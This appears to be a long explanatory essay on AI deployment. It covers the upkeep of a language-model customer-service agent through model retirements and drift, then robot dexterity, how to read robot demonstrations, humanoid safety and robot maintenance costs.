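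In one of Raffel's examples, the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built its own framework for running the program and taking screenshots, and used an inordinate amount of computing before changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He recommends improving the software around models that are already good enough, and making those models smaller. MacAgentBench supports his view, since the best set-up owed most of its advantage to ready-made recipes.

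Raffel is mostly discussing capability, though, and his examples have a person waiting to judge the result. A model good enough to suggest a recipe or a bug fix may be far from good enough to work unsupervised. The clearest evidence is the leading models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, whose questions are far below the limit of what the models can do. It is uncertain whether smaller models would be less reliable. In the Princeton study they were often as consistent as larger ones, but the newest and largest Claude models were the best at judging their own chances of success.

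Dependable work doesn't always require general intelligence. A calculator doesn't have it, and neither did the Sawyer robot that ran for years in an Oregon factory. Both did jobs that somebody had fully described in advance. Language models are useful for jobs that nobody has fully described, such as answering whatever customers ask, and the abilities in premise 3 start to matter there. An agent that meets a case outside its instructions has to notice that the case is unusual, then either work out what to do or ask.

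A company can often reduce that requirement by narrowing the job. Air Canada could have avoided its tribunal case by having the chatbot quote the refund policy word for word or pass every refund question to an employee. Such restrictions make the agent more dependable but leave more work for people, so they are worthwhile only if the questions the agent still handles are common enough to justify the system. A firm that wants an assistant for anything its staff might need can't narrow the job much, so it has more reason to care whether LeCun is right.

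## Keeping a deployed language-model system working

Even an agent with a narrow job, such as answering refund questions, needs upkeep after it goes live because the things it depends on change. The provider updates or withdraws the model, the company edits its policies and databases, customers ask questions nobody tested, and the checks meant to catch problems go out of date. Engineers call the gradual loss of quality "drift".

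Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut saves time now but creates more work later. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning accumulates this debt easily. The learned model is a small part of a working system, and the rest mostly collects data, checks it and monitors the results. A change to one input can shift everything the model does. Google trained its own models and chose when to replace them, but most companies that deploy a language model today rent it from a provider that makes that choice.

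### One agent over twelve months

This example uses an invented shoe retailer with a customer-service agent, but the model retirement dates are real. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, compiled them from the providers' own pages.

The agent starts work on November 1, 2025 and handles 10,000 conversations a month. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the replies. A cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorts incoming messages by subject, and OpenAI's o4-mini scores finished conversations so that staff can read the worst ones.

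On December 19, Anthropic gives 62 days' notice that it will shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt written for the old model includes an instruction to send "anything about money" to the refunds queue. The replacement model follows it literally, so questions about gift cards end up there. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, treats this as a normal hazard. A newer model may follow some instructions more strictly or interpret vague ones differently, so a company that switches models has to test every prompt again.

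In January the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60. Someone updates the help page but forgets an old FAQ that the agent also searches, so the agent sometimes tells customers 30 days and sometimes 60. In March new warehouse software starts listing an order that ships in two boxes as two orders, and the agent tells customers that part of their order is missing. Most models in the Princeton reliability study coped well when the experimenters renamed data fields, but a change in a field's meaning is probably harder to notice when its name stays the same.

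On April 14 Anthropic announces that Claude Sonnet 4 will shut down on June 15. Eight days later OpenAI schedules the end of o4-mini for October 23. If the retailer replaced the answering model and the scoring model at the same time and the average score rose, nobody could tell whether the answers had improved or the new scorer gave higher scores to answers of the same quality. Staff first have to run the old and new scorers on the same past conversations and compare the results with their own judgement.

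Customers keep making unusual requests. Suppose there are 100 kinds of request that each turn up once in 5,000 conversations. A test of 500 conversations before launch would include about ten of them. An agent handling 10,000 conversations a month would see about 86 in its first month. A request that turns up once in 100,000 conversations would take most of a year to appear, on average.

Providers can also change a model without announcing it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose. All nine offer dated versions of their models, but a general name points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, and only two providers publish a central list of which version that is. DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. A dated version is safer until the provider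 retires it, though the provider can still alter the filters around it or route requests differently. Outsiders cannot see such changes, so Abraham and Bucknall could show how hard they would be to detect but not how often they happen.

### What happens when a model retires

Kim searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, and the median one came 39 days after it.

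Of the genuine late replacements that two people read and classified, 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no breakage, so the 82% is not the share of applications that broke. Some of the applications counted in the 82% were probably not in use. Kim's search also looked for words such as "deprecated" and "model_not_found", and left out changes made more than 30 days before the provider's announcement. It would therefore not count a programmer who had already moved to a better model, so the 82% seems to overstate how unprepared people are.

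Longer notice seems to help. For Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 79% and 97% of replacements were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, and 14% of replacements were late. But it gave six months' notice for one image-reading model, and 97% of those replacements were late. People may have planned for the Assistants API closure because moving off it was a bigger job that meant rewriting code.

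In about 8% of genuine cases the failure was silent. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its error handling turned the unavailable model's error message into a default answer.

Replacing the model usually takes a small code change. The median change added 6 lines of code to applications that only send a prompt, 63 to agents, and 693 to applications with a fine-tuned model, which the developers had trained further on their own examples. Checking that the new model does the work as well as the old one is a larger job, and few people seem to do it. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do.

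*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and 70% relied on developers to test as a side task. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes two updates to the software around the model in Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. The updates raised the amount of text the model processed by 139% and 182%. Both passed every automated check because the project's more than 300 tests covered the program's functions but didn't measure how well the agent did a job or how much the job cost.

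### Brooks's prediction

Some of this upkeep goes on guardrails, which are the rules, filters and limits that keep a model from doing harm. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks predicted that by 2036 language models would be surrounded by "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". For most uses nobody had invented these mechanisms yet, and he expected "arms races" over them. He also thought the models worth deploying would be the ones that could explain which data led to which outputs.

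For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to check the output. One team let its agent read live systems and write bug reports but never change anything. The teams had improved reliability mostly through restrictions like these. They seldom retrained models, partly because they would have had to repeat the training at every upgrade. One team kept old models running beside new ones because the upgrade broke its workflows.

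Guardrails also cost money every day. Pan and colleagues found that some customer-facing agents have instructions of more than 10,000 tokens, which the model has to process at every call. At 10,000 tokens per call and eight calls per conversation, the shoe retailer's model would process 800 million tokens of instructions a month. Filters make mistakes too. A rule that sends every message containing "lawyer" to staff will also send them the customer who wants shoes to go with a lawyer costume, and somebody has to notice and adjust the rule.

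Brooks is therefore right about the machinery, although his prediction is so loose that almost any filter would support it. His claim about where companies will compete is less secure. In the ShellBench tests, the model usually mattered more than the software around it, and 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed paid for closed commercial models, choosing among the strongest they could get. His prediction about explanations has the least support so far. Brooks points to the links that Google's Gemini now gives with its answers, but these only help readers check a claim and don't show which training data produced it.

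### Letting models do the maintenance

A model could do much of the upkeep. It could replace a retired model's name, rerun the tests and rewrite the prompt until the scores recovered. Models are already involved in such work. Of the changes that Kim matched to retirements, 43% carried a tag naming an AI coding assistant as co-author. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and that several teams had seen fewer researchers at their help sessions. One team had stopped holding them. This fits the agents' high success rate at monitoring training runs.

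Maintaining a large program over a long period is harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks from 68 real programs. In each task, the agents had up to 20 rounds to reproduce improvements that people had made over an average of 233 days. Most of the 20 models broke something that had worked before in more than three quarters of the tasks, but two Claude Opus models did so in fewer than half. Newer models always beat older ones from the same company, and those released in 2026 improved by much more than their predecessors. The March results therefore probably understate what agents can do now.

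Agents do worse when they have to build on their own early decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times as the requirements grew. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed any of the 36 problems without a mistake. The scoring is strict, since an error at one stage can fail all the later ones, and the agents never saw the tests. On the core tests alone, GPT-5.5 passed 67% of stages. The code also deteriorated. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became increasingly concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Telling the agents to write clean code made the early code tidier but didn't slow the decline.

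Evidence from working software is less alarming. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.52 million changes to Google's code between April 2025 and April 2026, focusing on the programming language C++. AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting. The median AI-written change was also almost three times as long as the median human one, which may explain much of the difference. After submission, Google's programmers had to undo AI-written changes slightly less often than human ones. The lasting drawback was that functions written mostly by AI came to use 5 to 8% more processor time and memory, relative to where they started, than those written mostly by people.

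Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 AI-written files with 508 human-written ones in popular open-source projects. In the first month, the AI-written files received about half as many changes, and a smaller share of those changes were bug fixes. The AI-written code may have been good, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have gone unused, or that people may have avoided changing code they did not understand. People made 83% of the later changes to the AI-written files, though those files date from 2025 and agents probably do more of this work now. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found that 22.7% of the problems they traced to AI-written changes were still in the latest version of the code. Most were matters of style and structure rather than errors, and programmers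 also leave many such problems in code they write themselves.

How much maintenance a model can take over seems to depend mainly on whether someone has written down what counts as working. Where good tests exist, an agent can try repairs until the tests pass. At the shoe retailer, a person still has to decide whether 60 days is the right returns period.

### What checking costs

Surveys differ widely on how much time AI saves and how much of that time is spent checking its work. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports a survey, by an institute belonging to the AI software company Glean, in which workers saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Workday, another software company, surveyed 3,200 employees and found that 37% of the time saved went on correcting and rewriting, according to Quartz. The U.S.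 Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports much smaller savings, with 56% of those workers putting the figure at two hours or less.

Programmers have used agents longest, and their work has shifted towards checking. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers said they spent less time writing code, while reviewing was the one task that did not shrink. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Agents had lightened the workload of 83%, but 69% said that reading code line by line could not keep up with the amount agents produce. Many had stopped checking some things, and even among those who carefully reviewed most of the code, 61% often let an agent act without looking closely, such as when it ran a command or read a sensitive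 file. The sample is not representative, and it includes only developers who chose to use agents.

Whether checking pays depends on how long it takes compared with doing the work. Suppose the shoe retailer's staff need six minutes to handle a request themselves and two minutes to check the agent's answer. If they find a mistake they handle the request from scratch. A mistake that reaches a customer takes 20 minutes to put right, and every such customer complains. Upkeep of the whole system, including the tests and the model changes described above, takes one employee's full time, or 160 hours a month. Staff working without the agent would need 1,000 hours for the month's 10,000 requests. With it, they would need:

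| Hours of staff time a month | Agent right 90% of the time | Agent right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check every answer | 593 | 503 |
| Staff check one answer in ten | 503 | 224 |

When staff check everything, a tenfold cut in the agent's mistakes saves only 90 hours, because they still read 10,000 answers. Most of the benefit comes when staff can stop reading them, which is safe only if the company knows that the agent is right 99% of the time and that the remaining mistakes cost little. One promise like Air Canada's could cost the company far more than 20 minutes of staff pay.

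The two-minute check matters as much as the success rate. If a person needs time d to do a task and time c to check it, and the agent is right with probability q, checking everything saves time only when c is less than q × d. At a 90% success rate, the retailer's staff save time if a check takes less than 5.4 minutes, not counting upkeep. A refund is quick to check against a policy. Unfamiliar code may take as long to understand as to write, and 38% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task.

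Upkeep is also a bigger burden for small firms. A shop with 1,000 requests a month could answer them by hand in 100 hours, less than the 160 hours that the agent's upkeep would take. It would do better to buy the service from a supplier that spreads the maintenance over many customers, though someone at the shop would still have to tell the supplier when the returns policy changes.

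## Robot dexterity, and what a demonstration shows

The shoe retailer's agent can settle a refund, but somebody still has to unpack the returned shoes, check the soles and put the pair back in its box. That takes dexterity, the skill of handling objects, which includes gripping them, turning them, fitting them together and letting go at the right moment. People learn so much of this skill in childhood that they rarely notice using it.

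Dexterity is hard for robots because it involves contact with objects. A robot arm in empty air goes where its motors take it. When its fingers meet a shoebox, the outcome also depends on how hard they press, how slippery the cardboard is and how far it bends. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, says robotics is about deciding what forces to apply and when, although newcomers think it is about specifying motions. The motions follow from those forces and from whatever the robot touches. Objects out of sight are harder still, because a camera cannot see keys at the bottom of a bag that a person could find by feel.

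Engineers have mostly avoided the problem by using simpler hands. The parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that open and close together, dates from the 1960s and is still the most common robot hand. Suction cups lift parcels, and packaging companies have adapted their materials to suit the cups.

### Brooks's argument

Companies such as Figure and Tesla want humanoids to do any manual job a person can, and they film people doing chores so that a neural network can learn to copy the movements. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, argues that this will not work:

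1. The makers collect the wrong data. Video shows where hands go but not what they feel.
2. They train robots to learn the wrong thing. The usual aim is a policy, a rule that turns what the sensors report now into the next movement. People seem to follow a plan made of smaller tasks, and use touch to adjust it as they go.
3. Learning may not be the right approach, at least by itself.

In January 2026, Brooks was confident that the first two premises would hold for at least ten years, but acknowledged that the third might not hold up.

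His evidence for the first premise comes from the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long, but she still lit one. Touch clearly matters, but she had learned the skill with working fingertips and could still feel forces through her muscles, so the experiment can't show what a robot could learn without touch.

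One reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity falls far short of what factory work or nursing requires, and that humanoid makers promise robots that can replace people in those jobs.

The essay also makes a historical argument, which bears on the first and third premises. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, but in each case it started from data that people already knew how to prepare. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, send it and play it back.

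Brooks's warning is reasonable, but three past successes don't prove that later ones must follow the same path. Language models also weaken his argument somewhat, because most researchers expected a machine to need some experience of the world to master language, and he admits that the result surprised him too. Another reader raised this objection but partly answered it by pointing out that the internet supplied the text, and no store of data that large exists for hand movements.

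Robot hands have improved, and the best now match or surpass the dexterity of human hands, according to the Economist report in the Hindustan Times. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, says they are much less sensitive than human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Tianji Intelligence (2026) says its new hand can return its fingers to a position within 0.05 millimetres and press with a force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The company exhibited the hand in November without running it. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, guessed from videos that trained robots were precise to within one to three centimetres, hundreds of times coarser than Tianji's figure. If both figures are even roughly right, better mechanics alone will not close the gap.

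### Robots that manage without touch

In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Brooks cited them as things any eight-year-old can do. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with robots that have no force sensors. The neural network appears to infer force from a wrist camera that shows the robot's rubber fingers deforming. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it can also see the knife pressing into the bread.

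Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. His surprise is good evidence against at least the strong form of the first premise, because he had tried to choose tasks that would need more than that equipment.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of only 52% and often inconsistent performance. The company had not done everything it could to raise the rate, and most tasks took less than nine hours of data. It also trained a general image-and-language model on the same tasks without first giving it broad robot experience, and that version never succeeded. Practice on other tasks therefore helped a great deal, and optimists hope to exploit this on a larger scale.

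Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and the robot needed a tool to peel an orange. A Chinese company has since announced that its robot peeled an orange using only its hands, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But he warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the same robot fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take ten times as much data.

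### Nvidia's GR00T 2

In November 2026 the chip company Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, a neural network that controls robots. It takes recent camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, then predicts the next few seconds of video and the movements that would produce them. Nvidia trained it on 402,730 hours of video from cameras on people's heads, 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots and 10,184 hours of people using handheld grippers. More than 90% of these hours are the kind of data Brooks considers inadequate.

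Nvidia tested the model on 50 tasks. The average success rate was 40% with no demonstrations of the task on the robot's own body, 71% with one and 95% with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, and the extra training took half an hour on one gaming graphics card. *Practice Makes Precise*, Nvidia's announcement (Docca, 2026), adds that the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration.

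These figures are much better than Physical Intelligence's from a year earlier, but Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) explains that Nvidia picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations. This excluded tasks that stayed hard, so the 95% does not predict how the robot would do on a new chore. The model still learned the qualifying tasks remarkably fast.

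In a separate test on 72 tasks, success on a real robot rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia went from using none of the human video to using all of it, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). Brooks's critics can fairly say that video without touch therefore teaches robots something useful. He can reply that a 30% failure rate is far from human dexterity.

Robots running GR00T 2 also lit matches without touch data. Infobae does not say how long the robots took or how often they failed, so the comparison with the woman in Umeå is incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a screw left half turned. A person tightening the screw would feel that it was still loose.

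Nvidia also tried adding a reasoning model that divides a long job into steps, checks progress and decides what to do next. Robots then assembled a toy plane, a tractor and a car in 97% or 98% of attempts, compared with 71% to 84% without the model. This offers some support for Brooks's second premise, since the robots did better when something kept track of a plan. But a learned model did the planning, which doesn't support his third. The system was also slow, and when sorting rubbish the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

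### Coding agents at the controls

General-purpose coding agents can also control a robot directly by writing a short program to move it, looking at the result and revising the program. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested this on real robots with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The method succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations. Agents worked more efficiently when they could read notes from earlier attempts, and a weaker model did better when given a stronger model's notes.

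In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents improved the robots' policies. Each of eight two-armed robot stations had its own agent, which proposed changes, tried them and kept those that worked. The study reports 99% success on tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. That figure allows up to eight attempts at each subtask, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. If the attempts were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of success on each would reach 99% within eight. The real attempts were not independent, because each retry took account of the last failure. Recovering from errors is a valuable skill, but it is much less valuable when a failed attempt breaks the part being handled, such as a graphics card.

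In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied where such agents go wrong in 28,000 simulated runs across nine tasks. Some agents chose a grip that made the next step impossible, like holding a book by the edge that has to go into the shelf first. They also struggled with soft objects, which change shape as the robot handles them.

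None of this evidence shows dexterous robots in regular deployment, which is what Brooks's forecast is about. In his talk he estimated that a technique needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. His forecast that deployed dexterity will "remain pathetic" beyond 2036 is hard to test, though, because he allows that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

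### The blind gymnast

Jim Fan's "blind gymnast" problem comes from the way robots are trained in simulation. A program rewards the robot's controller for staying upright and moving as required, over a huge number of attempts on a floor that always behaves the same way. The controller learns which motor commands work on that floor, but it doesn't learn to look for kerbs because the simulation has none. Adding obstacles to the simulation helps only with the kinds that engineers think of.

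Robot sprinters at the Beijing games in August 2026 had trouble with a predictable task, stopping after the finish line. The winner of the 100 metres finished in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, and then crashed into a padded barrier. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that sparks flew from some of the runners, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all of them left on stretchers. The makers had evidently worked harder on running than on stopping. The 2025 winner had taken more than 20 seconds, so this was still a very large improvement in speed.

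Brooks calls such displays "humanoid robot theater". They mislead people because people judge how hard a task is for a robot by how hard it would be for them. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) pointed out that many robots that could do a backflip still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. A backflip on a known floor involves one body and one hard surface, so a simulator can reproduce it closely. Picking up a wet glass from a crowded sink is much harder to simulate.

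Simulators are improving. Nvidia's latest tools model cables, cloth and a strawberry squashing in a robot's grip, and can train thousands of simulated robots at once. World models could supply messier scenes than a programmer would write. Brooks thinks it is "wacky" to learn a world model from video games, because a game's code already contains its geometry and physics. That objection doesn't apply to models trained on video of real kitchens.

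Other companies collect data from real robots. AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai where people steer robots through tasks in settings that include a mock convenience store. Tau Robotics charges San Franciscans $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid robot and learns from the work. One Californian robotics boss estimates that 10,000 robots would gather data much faster than YouTube adds video.

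Training robots to copy remote operators would partly fill the gap left by the internet, but the robots also inherit the operators' limitations. Holson notes that most operators feel no force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. A group at MIT has tried to address these problems with a glove that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer feels resistance through the joints while sensors in the robot's fingers record touch. Brooks welcomes the work as a step beyond video.

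### How to read a demonstration

A demonstration proves that a robot did something once. Anyone who wants to infer more from it can ask some further questions:

- Who was controlling the robot? Most robots at the 2025 Beijing games had remote operators, according to Open's *The Robot Olympics*. In 2026 more than 40% of the 51 events required full autonomy, CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable* (2026) reports, so many still did not. A remote-controlled robot can show what its body is capable of, but it shows very little about its software.
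- Is the video uncut, and does it run at true speed? Benjie, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson's second and harder set of challenges, insists on a single uncut shot but no longer asks for true speed, because he thinks robot companies will never agree to it. He allows robots ten times as long as a person, which gives them 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover.
- Has the robot practised in this exact place, with these objects? The most useful test is to let a visitor move the table or bring a different sock.
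- How many attempts did it make, and do retries count? GR00T 2 and its reasoning model plugged in a set of chargers in 20 trials out of 20. A robot with a true success rate of 86% would do that about one time in 20, so even a perfect score leaves room for a failure rate that would annoy a factory.
- What happens when something goes wrong? A robot that picks up a dropped part is far more useful than one that freezes, and a humanoid that can't get up after a fall needs a person nearby.

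Holson argued in IEEE Spectrum that folding laundry became a popular demonstration partly because it suits current methods. Folding a towel takes little force, a simple pinch will hold it, a camera can see whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre does no harm. A robot that folds towels well may therefore be unable to button a shirt.

### Walking robots near people

A wheeled robot that loses power usually stops, but a walking one falls over. It stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and when it starts to tip, its motors swing a leg very fast to catch the fall. If that works, the ground absorbs the energy over the next few steps, but if it fails, the robot goes down with its metal legs still moving fast, and they may hit someone. Human legs store energy in their tendons, whereas most of today's humanoids have stiff legs and rely on powerful motors.

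The danger rises steeply with size. Multiplying every dimension of a robot by s multiplies its mass by s³, and the energy of a limb moving at the same speed grows by the same factor. Brooks concludes that a robot twice the size needs at least eight times the energy. The energy of a fall grows by s⁴, or 16 times when the size doubles, because the heavier body also falls from a greater height. People who feel safe beside a child-sized robot therefore shouldn't assume that a full-sized one is only a little more dangerous. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid when it is walking.

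Making a robot smaller makes it safer but also weaker, as two robots that run Nvidia's software illustrate. The larger is nearly six feet tall, weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms) and has a rated arm payload of 7 kilograms (Mitchell, *Nvidia unveils open humanoid robot for university research*, 2026). The smaller is 1.4 metres tall, weighs 40 kilograms and lifts 3 kilograms with each arm (NDTV Profit, *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough*, 2026). If each has its centre of mass halfway up, the larger releases about 600 joules when it topples over and the smaller about 275. Brooks points out that small humanoids cannot support an elderly person who needs help standing up, though care at home is one of the main arguments for the human shape.

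The standard safety device on industrial robots is a red button that cuts power to the motors, but pressing it on a balancing robot can make the robot fall on someone nearby. Brooks's company had a milder version of this problem with its Baxter and Sawyer robots, whose arms might have dropped onto someone when the power went off. Its engineers designed a circuit that used the current from the unpowered motors as a brake, so the arms sank slowly. Brooks thinks that a similar method may be possible for legs but that somebody still has to invent it.

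For now, the usual answer is to keep people away from the robots. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, wrote that separating robots from workers is normal industrial practice. The commenter gave 24 months, or around autumn 2027, as a conservative estimate for when a humanoid could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell, replied that he doubted that estimate.

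Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base, because he thinks they can be made safe sooner. Brooks expects the industry to move to similar designs and to keep calling the robots humanoids. Such a robot couldn't climb stairs, which would make it unsuitable for many homes but would matter in very few warehouses.

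## Robot breakdowns and the cost of maintenance

Sceptics think robots break down so often, and need so much attention, that they cost more than they save. Whether they do depends on the cost of repairs as well as how often robots break. A robot that broke every week could still save money if a new wrist cost $50 and took a minute to fit. Walking adds wear, because every step jolts a humanoid's ankles, knees and hips, and those joints have to survive millions of steps. Wheels avoid some of this wear.

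### What wears out

Repeated bending breaks wires. Each bend strains the copper slightly, and small cracks form and grow until the wire snaps, often inside its insulation where nobody can see. Gentle curves slow this down, but a humanoid has little room for them. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Roland Berger, counts 30 to 50 or more cables that have to pass through moving joints.

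The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Economist report in the Hindustan Times. Figure estimates in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its Figure 02 humanoids took 1.2 million steps in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. At that pace, each knee would bend 20 million times in roughly 42,000 hours, or nearly six years of 20-hour days. A wrist or finger may bend several times per step, so it would reach that count sooner.

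Motors overheat because their force rises in proportion to the current, while the heat in their windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the load quadruples the heat. A humanoid holding a box still at arm's length does no mechanical work, yet its shoulder motors draw current the whole time. Software can limit the current to protect the motors, but this makes the robot weaker or slower. Without a limit, the insulation ages until a motor fails.

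Gears turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Many robot joints use a harmonic drive, in which a thin steel cup flexes out of round with every turn of the motor. The drive is compact and has almost no play, but the cup can crack from fatigue, and a fall can damage its teeth.

Engineers have a standard formula for how long ball bearings last:

- L₁₀ = (C / P)³

The rated life of a ball bearing is L₁₀ = (C/P)³, where L₁₀ is the life, in millions of revolutions, that 90% of the bearings reach, P is the load, and C is the load at which that life is one million revolutions. A load 25% heavier therefore cuts the life roughly in half. The designer of a welding arm knows the load in advance and can choose a suitable bearing. A walking robot's bearings take a spike of load at each footfall, and Roland Berger lists their long-term wear in continuous walking as unproven.

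Hands may be the worst problem because they have the smallest parts, move the most and touch everything the robot handles. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use, so owners must replace them often and at high cost. On Figure's robots at BMW, the forearm, just behind the hand, failed most often. Figure had to fit three joints into a tight space that was hard to cool, along with a circuit board that relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. For its next model, Figure 03, it removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Machines usually become dependable this way, as engineers redesign the part that breaks most often and then start on the next one.

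Batteries wear out with use too. Humanoids run for two to eight hours on a charge. One that runs for four hours per charge and works 20 hours a day needs five charges a day. If its battery lasts 1,000 full charges, a common figure for lithium-ion cells, the owner will have to replace it after 200 days. Charging in 30 to 60 minutes, which a busy factory would prefer, shortens the battery's life further.

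A robot's reliability depends on the number of its parts as well as their quality. Roland Berger counts 25 to 35 actuators (motors with their gears and electronics) in a humanoid. If any one of them can stop the robot, the robot's failure rate is the sum of theirs. If each actuator fails once in 20,000 hours on average, a robot with 30 of them would break down about every 670 hours, and an arm with six about every 3,300.

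### Time between failures and time to repair

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one breakdown to the next. If breakdowns come at random, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/MTBF). A robot with an MTBF of 100 hours gets through an eight-hour shift 92% of the time and a 40-hour week 67% of the time. MTBF is different from lifespan, because a machine that averages 10,000 hours between failures while fairly new might still wear out at 15,000 hours, when many of its parts reach the end of their service lives together.

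Repair time runs from the moment the robot stops until it works again, so it includes waiting for a technician and for parts. Availability, the share of scheduled time in which a machine is fit to work, combines the two:

- availability = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

A robot that runs 100 hours between failures and takes eight hours to repair is available about 93% of the time (100/108). If waiting for a part extends the downtime to 48 hours, availability falls to about 68% (100/148).

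| MTBF | 1-hour swap | 8-hour repair | 48-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 99.0% | 92.6% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Availability depends only on the ratio of the mean time between failures to the repair time, so halving the repair time improves it as much as doubling the time between failures. Halving the repair time is often easier, since a factory can keep a spare forearm on a shelf, but it doesn't reduce the number of forearms the factory has to buy. The formula also assumes that repairs use up working time, though a factory that runs one shift can do many of them overnight.

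Quick repairs need people on call. In *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, Brooks says that once a company has 100 robots in the field, customers rely on them and the company needs a team ready around the clock. Keeping one technician on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that costs about $263,000 a year, or $2,600 per robot for a fleet of 100 and $26,000 for a fleet of ten. Small pilots therefore make maintenance look more expensive per robot than it would be at scale.

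### What an hour of robot work costs

A buyer wants to know what it costs to get as much work from a robot as a person does in an hour:

- cost per hour = (P / Y + M + S) / (H × A × v)

P is the robot's purchase price and Y is its working life in years. M is the yearly cost of repairs and S is the yearly cost of supervision. H is the number of scheduled hours in a year, A is availability, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

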